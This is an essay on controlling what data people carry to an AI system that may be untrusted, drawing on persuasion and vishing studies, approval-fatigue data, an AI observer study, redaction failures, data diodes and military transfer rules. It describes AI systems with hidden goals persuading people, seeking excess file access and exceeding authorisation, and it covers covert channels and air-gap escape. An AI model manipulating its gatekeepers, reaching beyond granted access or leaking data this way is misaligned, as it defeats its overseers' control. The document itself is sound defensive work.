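*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) reports the closest test of an actual handling rule, a role-play in which 240 people played a company secretary and took phone calls from an AI without knowing it was one. In one call, the AI sought confidential information, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. Four groups of 60 people received increasingly strict instructions.

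| Instructions to the secretary | Disclosed confidential information (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 |
| The same, with examples of what is sensitive | 23 |
| Be careful, because callers have tricked this company before | 20 |

Clearer rules more than halved the number of disclosures, but a third of the most strongly warned group still gave in. The data was invented, and real employees would have more to lose. But the model dates from 2023, and today's models are much more capable. A courier also knows that the request comes from an AI, whereas these secretaries did not. Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 had deflected the request, for example by offering to pass the call to a colleague or asking for an email. The rules of the AI-box game forbid gatekeepers from doing this, but an employer can make it standard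 practice.

### Trust, attachment and people as sensors

A courier may work with the same system for months, much longer than most of these experiments lasted. In the study by Velez and colleagues, trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over four weeks of ordinary use, before any covert persuasion began. But in the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, the AI became less persuasive as the questions went on. They link this to people noticing that it was unreliable, since it steered them towards wrong answers about half the time. A finance team that got good advice from a system for a year would have no such warning, even if one of the system's requests was improper.

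Attachment could also make refusal harder. After a study that took about 20 minutes, one participant wrote of the reciprocal chatbot tested by Zhan and colleagues, "I feel like I'm chatting with a friend on a messaging app". These experiments measured trust rather than attachment, so they cannot show whether a courier who is fond of the system would bend the rules. Dependence may have a similar effect, even without fondness. Armstrong worries that society could come to rely on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to turn it off, and a finance team that cannot close its books without the system has the same problem on a smaller scale. The resets he recommends for oracles would stop a system from learning which reasons persuade a particular courier, but the courier would still remember the system.

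In the *Noema* essay *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Bhatt argues that people are becoming a "Human API", a set of sensors that software can call on when it needs information about the physical world. An agent might ask a junior doctor to check whether a patient's legs are swollen, or someone who lives near a bridge to photograph the water level. An agent with access to someone's messages could work out who answers fastest and who tends to comply, and use that to choose whom to ask. In Bhatt's hypothetical example, an agent that needs a busy user's Social Security number gets it by calling the user's mother.

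Couriers, too, risk becoming sensors if they fetch whatever the system requests and stop deciding whether it should have the information. The organisation can reduce this risk by choosing the courier itself and not letting the system direct requests to particular people. Bhatt also proposes logging every query an agent puts to a person and capping the number per hour. For couriers, a cap would limit repeated requests and make it less likely that a courier becomes overloaded and approves requests without reading them.

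### Rotation, short written requests and a silent observer

Rotating couriers would prevent any one person from building up months of trust in the system. A new courier would also read each request without having heard the system's arguments for earlier ones. But new couriers know less about the accounts and what the system has already received, so they may choose worse material. Rotation can even backfire if the system can repeat a refused request to the next courier. If each of five couriers has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 41%. A shared log of refusals would help. None of the experiments above tested rotation, so the case for it rests on arguments like these. Yudkowsky suggested AI-box games with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try.

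The evidence is better for keeping requests short and in writing. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait around 90 seconds before replying, much like a human debater. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its entire advantage over elite debaters with extra coaching. But it was still as persuasive as those debaters, who moved opinions by almost ten points. A word limit therefore weakens the system's influence without removing it. Fifty words are enough to ask for two suppliers' real names, though perhaps not to explain an obscure fault in the code. A written request also gives the courier time to check with someone else before replying.

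That person could be a colleague who never talks to the system. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 120 people, using a second AI as the observer. It read each conversation and sent the participant private advice, but could not block anything or write to the first AI. When the first AI had a hidden goal, participants made the decision that served that goal 65.4% of the time without the observer and 30.4% with it. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get access to the user's entire home folder to build a simple website, and the observer cut its success rate by 39 percentage points.

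The observer was a weaker model than the one it was watching, which suggests that a human colleague might not need to match the system's ability. But an AI observer reads every message without getting tired, which a colleague may not be able to do. The system's arguments can also persuade a colleague who reads them, even if the system cannot reply to their doubts. To avoid this, the company could show the colleague only the list of files and the rules, but that would also hide any good reason for an exception.

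Wachowiak and colleagues also tested whether an AI was more persuasive when it had the person's personality scores and answers about their knowledge. They found no significant improvement, but the study may have been too small to detect one. The test is relevant to Chalmers's advice to keep information about people from the system.

However, when the first AI was honest, people with an observer made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the file scenario, they were less willing to give an honest assistant access to a folder that it had good reason to read. Most of them still offered to upload particular files or paste in the relevant text, which made them couriers.

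## How well people judge what to hand over

A courier can choose badly even when nobody is trying to influence them. They may be tired, unsure of the rules or on the fortieth file of the day. Some of the best evidence on how well people stay attentive comes from approval prompts, where a person allows or refuses one action at a time. Anthropic published a large study of these in August 2026, when it announced an automated check to replace most of the prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code.

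### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers supplied by a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

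The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. With this many testers, chance would move that figure by only about two percentage points. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
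|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Having a person review whatever the check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped in this study from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, about 5%, so the commands the check missed were also harder than average for people to catch.

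Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Tiredness or habit is the obvious explanation, but the later figure may also partly reflect which testers were left, because people who click quickly see more prompts. Anthropic does not report how many testers got past 50 prompts or how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

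There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had changed the default, so it had an interest in the automated check doing well. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, which probably made them less careful than an engineer at work. But they knew someone was watching, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to spot.

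A check could also score well by blocking almost everything. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. That version missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, a worse result on real mistakes than the 89% would suggest. Anthropic warns that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the testers' results are a poor guide to how well such review works.

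The main limitation for couriers is that approving a command takes one click, whereas a courier has to find and choose a document. But when the system working on the double payments asks for six files by name and the courier simply attaches them all, the courier is in much the same position as the testers. Redaction can also become a long run of small decisions. Five invoices with a dozen fields each require 60 choices about what to keep or remove, most of them easy and dull.

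### Prompts and plans

Anthropic calls the wider problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. Most of the commands are probably safe, and even a very attentive user would accept nearly all of them, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless.

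Users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of all prompts, while testers in the experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous ones. The two groups are different, but if their habits are similar, people are four or five times as likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command as an ordinary prompt. They seem to read some of the prompts, but not enough to be relied on to catch the dangerous ones.

Users behave differently when Claude proposes a plan, which describes what it intends to do before it starts. They reject 39% of plans. People have a reason to read a plan because it comes up less often than a permission prompt, covers more of the work, and can waste an afternoon if it's bad. The difference suggests that people scrutinise a few important decisions more closely than many small ones.

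It does not show that people are better at noticing danger in plans. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or have just thought of something to add, and neither reason has much to do with safety. Refusing a plan also wastes little effort, since no work has begun. To find out whether people catch more of the dangerous plans, researchers would have to repeat the August experiment with a harmful step hidden in a plan.

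Still, a company could try this by having the courier and a manager agree on a disclosure plan at the start, rather than asking the courier to judge each request as it arrives. For the invoices, the plan might allow the table layout, the payment program and up to 20 invoices from any months, but exclude bank details and everything in the mailbox. The courier would then check each request against the plan, and both people would have to decide on anything outside it.

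Couriers can easily misjudge what to hand over when a single decision covers too much. Approving the release of "the accounts database" is a weighty decision, but nobody can read 1,000 invoices before making it. Couriers also have a practical reason to hand over too much, because exporting a whole table takes a minute and picking out the right 20 rows may take an hour. A plan for what to hand over is useful only if it is short enough to read and specific enough to exclude some material.

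Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

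This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so a difference in what gets flagged could produce a gap even if both modes were equally safe. Still, serious unrequested harm got through in real projects even when a person was approving the actions, which counts against the idea that people were careless only because the experiment was artificial.

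### What people paste

Records of real chatbot conversations show what people hand over without being asked. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied chats from WildChat, whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record what they typed. They found personally identifiable information, such as names and contact details, in 48% of the conversations about translation and 16% of those about editing code.

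Neither task is about personal matters. A likely explanation is that people focus on the result they want, so they paste a whole letter to get it translated or a whole program to get one function fixed. A courier could easily do the same. Someone who needs help with a payment program may copy the entire file, including a line with a test customer's address.

Not all of this is over-disclosure. A translator needs the letter, and the name at the bottom may be harmless or already public. The contributors were members of the public using a free service, with no employer's rules to follow. The figures measure how often people include identifying details with a task, but not how often a trained courier would have removed them.

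Training may help less if people disagree about what the rules mean. In Western University's *Conversational AI is a Privacy Trap that's Easy to Ignore*, a teacher at the Canadian university describes an exercise in which participants hear ten ways of using AI and hold up a green card for acceptable, yellow for uncertain or red for inappropriate. Even well-informed professionals give inconsistent answers. The classroom exercise is informal and has no published figures, but it is easy to copy. A company could give its couriers the same ten uses, see where they disagree, and rewrite the rules that caused the disagreement.

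The same teacher suggests a way to avoid some of these decisions. Instead of pasting in a student's angry email about a grade, a lecturer could first try describing the situation in general terms. Similarly, a courier can write "Two suppliers have the same address, and their names differ only in 'Ltd' and 'Limited'", which gives the system enough information about a possible double entry without naming either firm. But the courier has to understand the evidence well enough to describe it, and the system cannot detect anything the description leaves out.

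### The cyber chief's files

Experience in security does not guarantee good judgement either. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala had put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025 (Sakellariadis, *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*). He was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the US government's civilian networks. CISA's parent department blocked ChatGPT for other employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for and received special permission. The uploads set off several automated security warnings.

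Four officials who spoke anonymously told Politico that none of the files were classified and that they included documents marked "for official use only", which the government uses for sensitive information that is not for public release. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* also describes the marking correctly. Some later accounts, including the essay from Western University, instead describe the files as classified.

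Classification is a formal system for national security secrets, backed by legal penalties, and most people who work with classified files know not to paste them into a website. But much sensitive material, such as contracts, staff lists, drafts and network diagrams, is not classified. A rule for couriers that covered only classified files would have let the CISA documents through.

The kind of mistake is less clear. The marking was on the documents, so they should have been easy to recognise as sensitive. Gottumukkala may have thought that permission to use the tool also covered the files. CISA described the permission as "short-term and limited", and Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala in a letter what the limits were and whether anyone had given guidance on them. If the limits were vague, the agency had approved a person and a tool without deciding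 which documents he could put into it.

The automated warnings flagged the uploads, which many organisations would have missed, but did not prevent them. Grassley also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, and if not, why not. Once the material is on another company's computers, the agency can do little more than ask for its removal.

### Failed redactions

Couriers can also recognise sensitive material, try to remove it and fail. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, filed a court document with several passages blacked out. The black bars covered the text without deleting it, so reporters copied the passages into another document and read them. They revealed that prosecutors believed Manafort had shared campaign polling data with an associate, Konstantin Kilimnik.

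Covering text in a PDF with a black bar is particularly dangerous when the file goes to an AI system. A PDF often stores its text separately from the shapes drawn on top, and software that prepares documents for a language model commonly extracts the text and ignores the shapes. The system can therefore receive a sentence that the courier sees only as a black bar. To catch this, the courier has to check what the system will receive, for example by converting the file to plain text and reading the result.

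Missing something by accident is probably a more common problem, and it gets worse as the number of documents grows. Suppose a courier blanks out bank account numbers by hand and gets each one right 99% of the time. With five invoices, each containing one number, the courier has a 95% chance of removing them all. With 1,000 such invoices, the courier would miss about ten numbers on average and have roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing none. These figures assume that the courier stays equally alert throughout, which the August study suggests is optimistic.

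A courier can keep account numbers out of a table by deleting the whole column before exporting it. This takes one decision instead of 1,000, and a colleague can easily check it. It doesn't work for emails, notes and code comments, where an account number can appear anywhere and in any format. A supplier might write "same account as last time, ending 4471" in a message about something else. Search tools will find many such details, but a person still has to read the rest, so the safest mailbox extract is usually short.

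### The Copenhagen enzymes

Even when couriers choose and redact well, they generally cannot see what happens to the material afterwards. People argued publicly about this in the autumn of 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI had made a biological discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a known type of enzyme next to a long series of DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

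Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already made the discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carries the New York Times report that made the dispute widely known. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on that report, the team had studied the enzymes for four years and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but had not published. The researchers had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

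Anthropic denied this. It said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give a different account of where the idea came from. They write that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual.

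Mestre claims less than some headlines suggest. He told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", as Hunt reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), but he did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he accepted that he could not show that Anthropic had used his work, and thought it more plausible that human experts had guided the search more than Anthropic implied.

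The agents could plausibly have found the system independently. The DNA was in databases they searched, and earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Two groups looking at the same viruses may well notice the same striking pattern, so the resemblance between their findings is weak evidence that information passed from one to the other.

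However, the transcripts do not rule out Mestre's concern, because they record what the agents did during the search, and the concern is about what the model might have learned months before. Training on text about these repeats could have made the model more likely to treat them as noteworthy, even if the transcripts don't show why. Anthropic's statement about training addresses this directly, but outsiders cannot check it. They also cannot compare the two sets of results in full, because the Copenhagen work is unpublished.

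Account settings don't settle the matter either, because they show only what a company may do with users' information, and users have to trust the company about what it did. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions used accounts whose owners had agreed to data use for training and analysis, so the company has permission to train on some users' sessions. That permission isn't evidence that it trained on Mestre's, and the company says it didn't.

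A similar dispute arose in mathematics. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether extensive work that he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, the company's coding agent, could have contributed. OpenAI said its investigation had ruled out their recent Codex activity, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarizes a report in *Science*. Here too, the company that received the information also investigated what had happened to it.

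Mestre has decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. That prevents further handovers, but the team may already have shared part of its four years of research. A stricter courier might have withheld the unpublished sequences and asked only for help with general code. The team would then have lost some of the help it wanted, and it had no particular reason at the time to see Anthropic as a competitor. The company formed its biology research group only in the spring of 2026.

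An organisation can get firmer promises about its data than an individual researcher can. Western University notes that business and institutional customers often have contracts that bar the provider from training on their data. But depending on the service, the provider may still store a conversation temporarily, log it for safety monitoring or send it to a human reviewer. The courier at the company with the double payments therefore also has to consider which model receives an invoice. An invoice that is safe to show to a model on the company's own computers may not be safe to send to a model on someone else's, where the company cannot inspect the logs or confirm that the file is gone.

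## Air gaps, data diodes and carrying data by hand

A company that worries about a provider's logs can run the model on its own air-gapped machine and have someone carry every file across. Armies, intelligence agencies and operators of industrial plants have carried data to air-gapped machines for decades. In the 1960s, Paul Karger worked for the US Air Force on separate computers for data at different levels of secrecy. More than a dozen times a day, he had to log off the Confidential computer, cross a yard to another hut and show a pass to an armed guard to get to the Secret one.

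### Secrecy and tampering

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality and integrity. Data has confidentiality if only those with permission can read it, and integrity if only those with permission can change it. In the invoice case, a leak of suppliers' bank details would breach confidentiality, while a false account number in the payment file would breach integrity.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) set out the classic rules for confidentiality. Military planners feared that an enemy might hide malicious code in a program and wait for someone with a high clearance to run it. Checking the user's clearance would not stop such a program, so the model restricts programs as well as people. A program may not read data above its own level ("no read up") or write data to a lower level ("no write down"). A malicious program running at Secret can still read Secret files,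 but it cannot copy them into an Unclassified folder for its author to collect.

Ken Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) reversed these rules to protect integrity. Under his rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. A railway's passenger displays, for example, may take data from the signalling system but must not be able to change it.

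If the company with the double payments treats its finance network as both more secret and more trustworthy than the AI system, the two sets of rules lead to opposite results.

| Transfer | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices go from the finance network to the AI system | Forbidden, because secrets would flow down | Allowed |
| A repaired payment program goes from the AI system to the finance network | Allowed | Forbidden, because untrusted code would flow up |

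If the company enforced both, nothing could pass in either direction, so a courier arrangement depends on people making exceptions. For example, one person approves sending five particular invoices down to the system, and someone approves bringing a repaired program back up.

Military systems need exceptions too, for instance when an analyst cuts a Top Secret report down to a Secret version. Bell and LaPadula's rules don't cover how to do this safely. The computer scientist John McLean imagined a system that obeys both rules but has an administrator who relabels files at a lower level whenever a user asks. Any user could then read any file without breaking the rules. Bell replied that the model does not allow relabelling. A courier who hands over whatever the AI system requests would still have much the same effect as McLean's administrator.

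### A cable with one fibre missing

A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in one direction only. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999) describes one that Australia's defence research organisation built from shop-bought parts. Two fibre-optic units are normally connected by two fibres, one for each direction, and each unit has a light for sending and a sensor for receiving. Stevens left out the fibre from the receiving computer back to the sending one. The sending unit would not work unless its sensor detected light, so Stevens added a third unit solely to provide that light.

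Anyone can check the device by looking at the cables. It stops secrets leaking from the receiving computer even if both computers run malicious software, because there is no fibre to carry data back. It needs a locked room, since someone could add the missing fibre or run another cable around the device.

The drawback is that the receiver can't confirm that anything has arrived. Stevens's software gives each transmission a serial number. If numbers 41 and 43 arrive, the receiving computer can detect that 42 is missing, but it can't request it again. A person has to carry the list of missing numbers back to the sending side. Stevens rules out returning the list electronically, because an electronic return path could become a covert channel, the kind of hidden leak that worried Lampson. The sender can also transmit everything twice, which halves the link's capacity. But Stevens cites tests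 in which a well-configured receiver lost nothing at up to 98% of the capacity of a ten-megabit link.

Some software, such as programs that keep two databases synchronized, needs confirmation that the data it sends has arrived. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) explains that these confirmations can leak secrets even if they contain only the word "received". If the secret side controls when each confirmation is sent, a malicious program there can encode a message in the timing. With a short delay for 0 and a long one for 1, it could leak a random eight-digit account number in about 27 confirmations.

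The pump, a device from the US Naval Research Laboratory, sits between the two sides and stores each incoming message in a buffer. The pump itself confirms receipt to the sender, and it passes the message on separately. It delays each confirmation by a random amount, and bases the average delay on how quickly the secret side has recently accepted messages, so that the sender doesn't get too far ahead of the receiver. The secret side can still influence the average delay but no longer controls the timing of each confirmation, so the pump reduces the leak without eliminating it.

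Britain's Royal Air Force used a pump to link two inventory databases, a Restricted one for items such as jet fuel and a Secret one for items such as nuclear bombs. After the Cold War, the classification rules eased, and almost all the information still Secret was static, such as operating manuals. To save money, the air force put it on a CD and locked it in a safe. Hand delivery is much easier for information that rarely changes. In the invoice case, a courier might carry the layout of the database tables across once a year, but new payments every day.

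### Which way the diode points

A company could install a data diode between its network and the AI system, pointing either way. The direction determines what the diode prevents over that link.

| Event | Diode points towards the AI system | Diode points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system receives company data | Possible | Prevented |
| The AI system sends out what it has learned | Prevented | Possible |
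| The AI system sends something that damages company records | Prevented | Possible |
| Someone on the company network tampers with the AI system | Possible | Prevented |

If the diode points towards the system, the company can send it invoices, and the system can't alter a record or crash a server over the link. Stevens recommends this design for protecting a carefully controlled network that has to send data to a less controlled one. But the system can't send its answer back over the link. Someone has to read it off a screen or carry it out, so a person can check it first.

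If the diode points away from the system, answers can leave through it but nothing can enter, so a courier has to bring the system everything it needs. The risk is that a program on the receiving side might act on an answer before anyone has read it. Stevens warns that a diode does not stop harmful code from travelling in the permitted direction, and suggests adding virus checkers and other filters.

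Installing one data diode in each direction creates a two-way connection. The system could send a request through one and receive a file through the other. If a program on the company's side answered those requests automatically, the system would have direct access.

A diode doesn't limit what the company chooses to send. It can carry the entire accounts database as easily as five invoices, and some products are designed to do so. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *unidirectional gateway* as one-way hardware combined with software that replicates databases. Behind such a gateway, the AI system could have its own copy of all 1,000 invoices and search it repeatedly. It couldn't change the originals, but it could read every supplier's bank details. For a courier, a diode replaces the USB stick and makes the transfer safer, but a person still has to choose the files.

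### The data transfer agent

In the US defence industry, the person who moves data off a classified computer is called a data transfer agent. The job requires three signatures on the *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*, a template from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' handling of classified information. A manager requests the appointment and agrees to have staff make transfers to unclassified systems "only when absolutely necessary". The agent confirms that they have received training, understand the risks and accept responsibility for following the procedure. A security officer certifies that the agent knows the guides to what is classified.

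The form also gives any disc made on a classified system the highest classification of anything on that system, even if the disc holds only an unclassified file. The disc keeps that classification until an agent has completed the transfer procedure. A company could apply the same cautious default to its AI system by treating every file as unsuitable until a courier has reviewed it.

On SIPRNet, the US military's network for Secret information, every machine must also have writing to removable media switched off by default, according to STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a checklist entry dated 17 June. A senior official must approve each person who may transfer data, and a security manager keeps the list. Under similar rules, an AI system would gain little by persuading an ordinary clerk to copy the accounts database, because the clerk's computer would not write it to a drive,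 and the system would have to persuade one of a few trained people instead.

*Trusted Download*, an older guide from the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, accepts as safe only one method of getting unclassified information out of a classified system. Someone prints the information, and a "Knowledgeable User", who knows both the subject and the classification rules, reads the printout. Staff can then scan the pages into the other system. Paper is safer because it holds only what is visible on the page. Printing and scanning the Manafort court filing, for example, would have removed the text under its black bars.

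The guide also permits electronic transfers in a few simple formats, and its instructions show how much hidden content a modern file can contain. To check a PowerPoint presentation, the reviewer opens the notes, headers and master slides, then separates the objects on every slide and moves them to see what is behind them. For a Word document, the reviewer turns on hidden text and looks through tracked changes, comments and footnotes. Spreadsheets must first be converted to plain text. The reviewer must also consider aggregation, where files that are harmless separately become sensitive together.

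After the review, the agent copies the files to a factory-new disc, checks that nothing else is on it, and records what was released, when, and who was involved. New discs would also suit a person carrying data to an AI system. A USB stick that is plugged into the system's machine and then taken away is a slow two-way link, so a courier should leave the disc behind or destroy it.

The same guide prohibits transferring compiled programs out of Windows systems. Instead, a reviewer reads the human-readable source code, and someone rebuilds the program on the other side. The rule is meant to keep secrets from getting out, but it would also be sensible for an AI system's answers. The company with the double payments could accept a repaired payment program as source code and refuse a compiled one.

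Even the paper method can miss sensitive information, because the guide lets the reviewer read as little as 20% of a large printout. Suppose a 500-page printout has a password on one page, and the reviewer reads 100 pages chosen at random. The reviewer has an 80% chance of missing it. If ten pages contain passwords, the chance of missing all ten is still about one in ten. Sampling is a reasonable way to discover that an entire document has the wrong label, but it can't reliably find a single mistake. This matters more when the recipient is an AI system, which can read all 400 pages that the reviewer skipped.

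### Australia's rules of June 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published *Data transfers* on 9 June 2026. It covers data imports and exports, and makes anyone who transfers data accountable for that transfer. People who bring data in by hand must scan it for malicious code and active content (parts of a file that can run, such as macros). A file that fails a check stays in quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it.

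People taking data out must check it for markings that show it should not leave. For Secret and Top Secret systems, a "trustworthy source" must also review the data and sign it digitally. The source can be the chief information security officer, or a person or service the officer has authorised. A digital signature is a code calculated from the file with a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. Before the data leaves, staff validate the signature and search the text for keywords.

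The signature ties the approval to one exact file. In the invoice case, a manager could sign the five redacted invoices, and the AI system's machine could reject any file without a valid signature, including the unredacted version if a courier brought it by mistake. But the signature does not show that the manager read the invoices carefully.

The directorate also requires a log of every transfer. Ideally the log records who authorised the transfer, what data moved, from where to where, when, why and how. Staff must check at least part of the log every month, and all of it for Secret and Top Secret systems. The directorate wants these checks to reveal abuse and unusual patterns of use.

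For an AI courier, the log would be most useful for spotting information that builds up over many handovers. Twelve small handovers in a month might each look reasonable but together contain most of the supplier list. The courier deciding on the twelfth might not notice, especially if different people had handled the others. A monthly check could come as much as a month after the system had read everything, so a company would do better to check the log before each handover.

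### From discs to gateways

The people with the most experience of carrying data by hand are automating some of that work. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) announces one such change at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the US military's networks. The agency had approved an Amazon Web Services gateway to transfer data between its unclassified and classified software development environments. The article calls old methods "like manual CD burning" cumbersome and promises faster transfers, but gives no figures for either method.

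An older gateway, which the US Air Force first released in 1988, shows how such systems divide the work between software and people. According to CSIAC, a US defence information centre, automatic filters check each file for viruses, forbidden keywords, file type and digital signature. If a filter flags a file, the gateway moves it from the queue to a human reviewer's inbox. The gateway handles over 140 file types, while the manual procedure allows only a few simple ones. CSIAC calls the problem with separate networks "information isolation", almost the phrase Anthropic used when it introduced its standard for connecting models to data.

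Filters spare people most of the small, repetitive decisions that cause approval fatigue. But a reviewer who sees only flagged files will miss any problem the filters were not set to find. The military can reduce this risk because its documents carry classification labels that a program can check. Few companies label every invoice and email, so a filter in front of an AI system would often have to classify files by their content.

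### What people have carried across

In 2008, malware called Agent.btz got into the US military's classified networks from a flash drive in the Middle East. According to CHDS, a homeland security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School, someone had used the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Pellerin (2010) reports in *Lynn: cyberspace is new domain of warfare* that the incident led the defence department to stop relying on passive defences and add more layers.

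The cleanup took nearly 14 months, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some insiders doubted this. Either way, the person with the drive was moving data up from a less secret network to a more secret one, which Bell and LaPadula's rules allow but Biba's would have forbidden. An organisation that thinks only about leaks can easily overlook what its own staff bring in.

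Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, also arrived with people who had permission to be there. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes the security analyst Ralph Langner as saying that contractors unknowingly brought it in on their own devices. The plant had strong protections, but the contractors' companies did not, and no guard challenged what the contractors carried. If a company closely guards the AI system's machine but not the courier's laptop or the office computer used to prepare the files, an attacker could similarly target one of those.

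People also connect drives that nobody has given them. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around a University of Illinois campus in April 2015. People took 290 (98%) and opened files on at least 135 (45%). The researchers could detect only opened files, so the share of drives plugged in lies somewhere between those figures. Someone opened a file on the first drive within six minutes, and the median time was 6.9 hours.

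In a survey afterwards, 68% of respondents said they had wanted to find the owner, and 18% said they were curious. No precautions had been taken by 68% of respondents. People opened files on 29% of the sticks with a return address and 45% of the unlabelled ones, which fits a wish to return them, though the difference could be due to chance. Curiosity also played a part, since nearly half of the people whose first choice of file was analysed opened holiday photos first.

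The campus was not a secure site, and nobody there had signed anything like the transfer agent's form, so the results don't show how often a trained courier would connect a strange drive. They do suggest that good intentions don't stop people from connecting one, since most of these people were trying to do someone a favour. Couriers usually want to help too, which is a reason to block unapproved drives on the machine itself as well as forbid them.

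### A machine that asks

Rules for air-gapped networks generally treat the isolated machine as passive. They assume it may hold secrets or have a virus, but not that it will ask people for files or explain why it needs them. Some safeguards work equally well if it does. A missing fibre link blocks a superintelligence as surely as it blocks a virus, unless someone installs one. Approved couriers, blocked drives, signed files and logs also restrict what people can do, however cleverly someone has argued for an exception.

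Researchers have begun to design air gaps specifically for AI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes Guillotine, a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali that treats advanced AI as a potential rogue actor. Guillotine is a hypervisor, software that runs other systems and controls their access to the hardware. The design adds an air gap and physical fail-safes similar to those of nuclear power plants. Protection beyond the air gap is useful because researchers have sent data out of isolated computers using sound, heat and radio waves. These demonstrations generally need software on the isolated machine to send the data, which an uncooperative AI system could do.

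Procedures that depend on judgement are harder to apply to AI systems. A data transfer agent should move data only when absolutely necessary, and a colleague normally explains the need. With an AI system, the explanation may come from the system itself. A company could require a manager who knows the task to write down the reason for each handover independently of the system's request.

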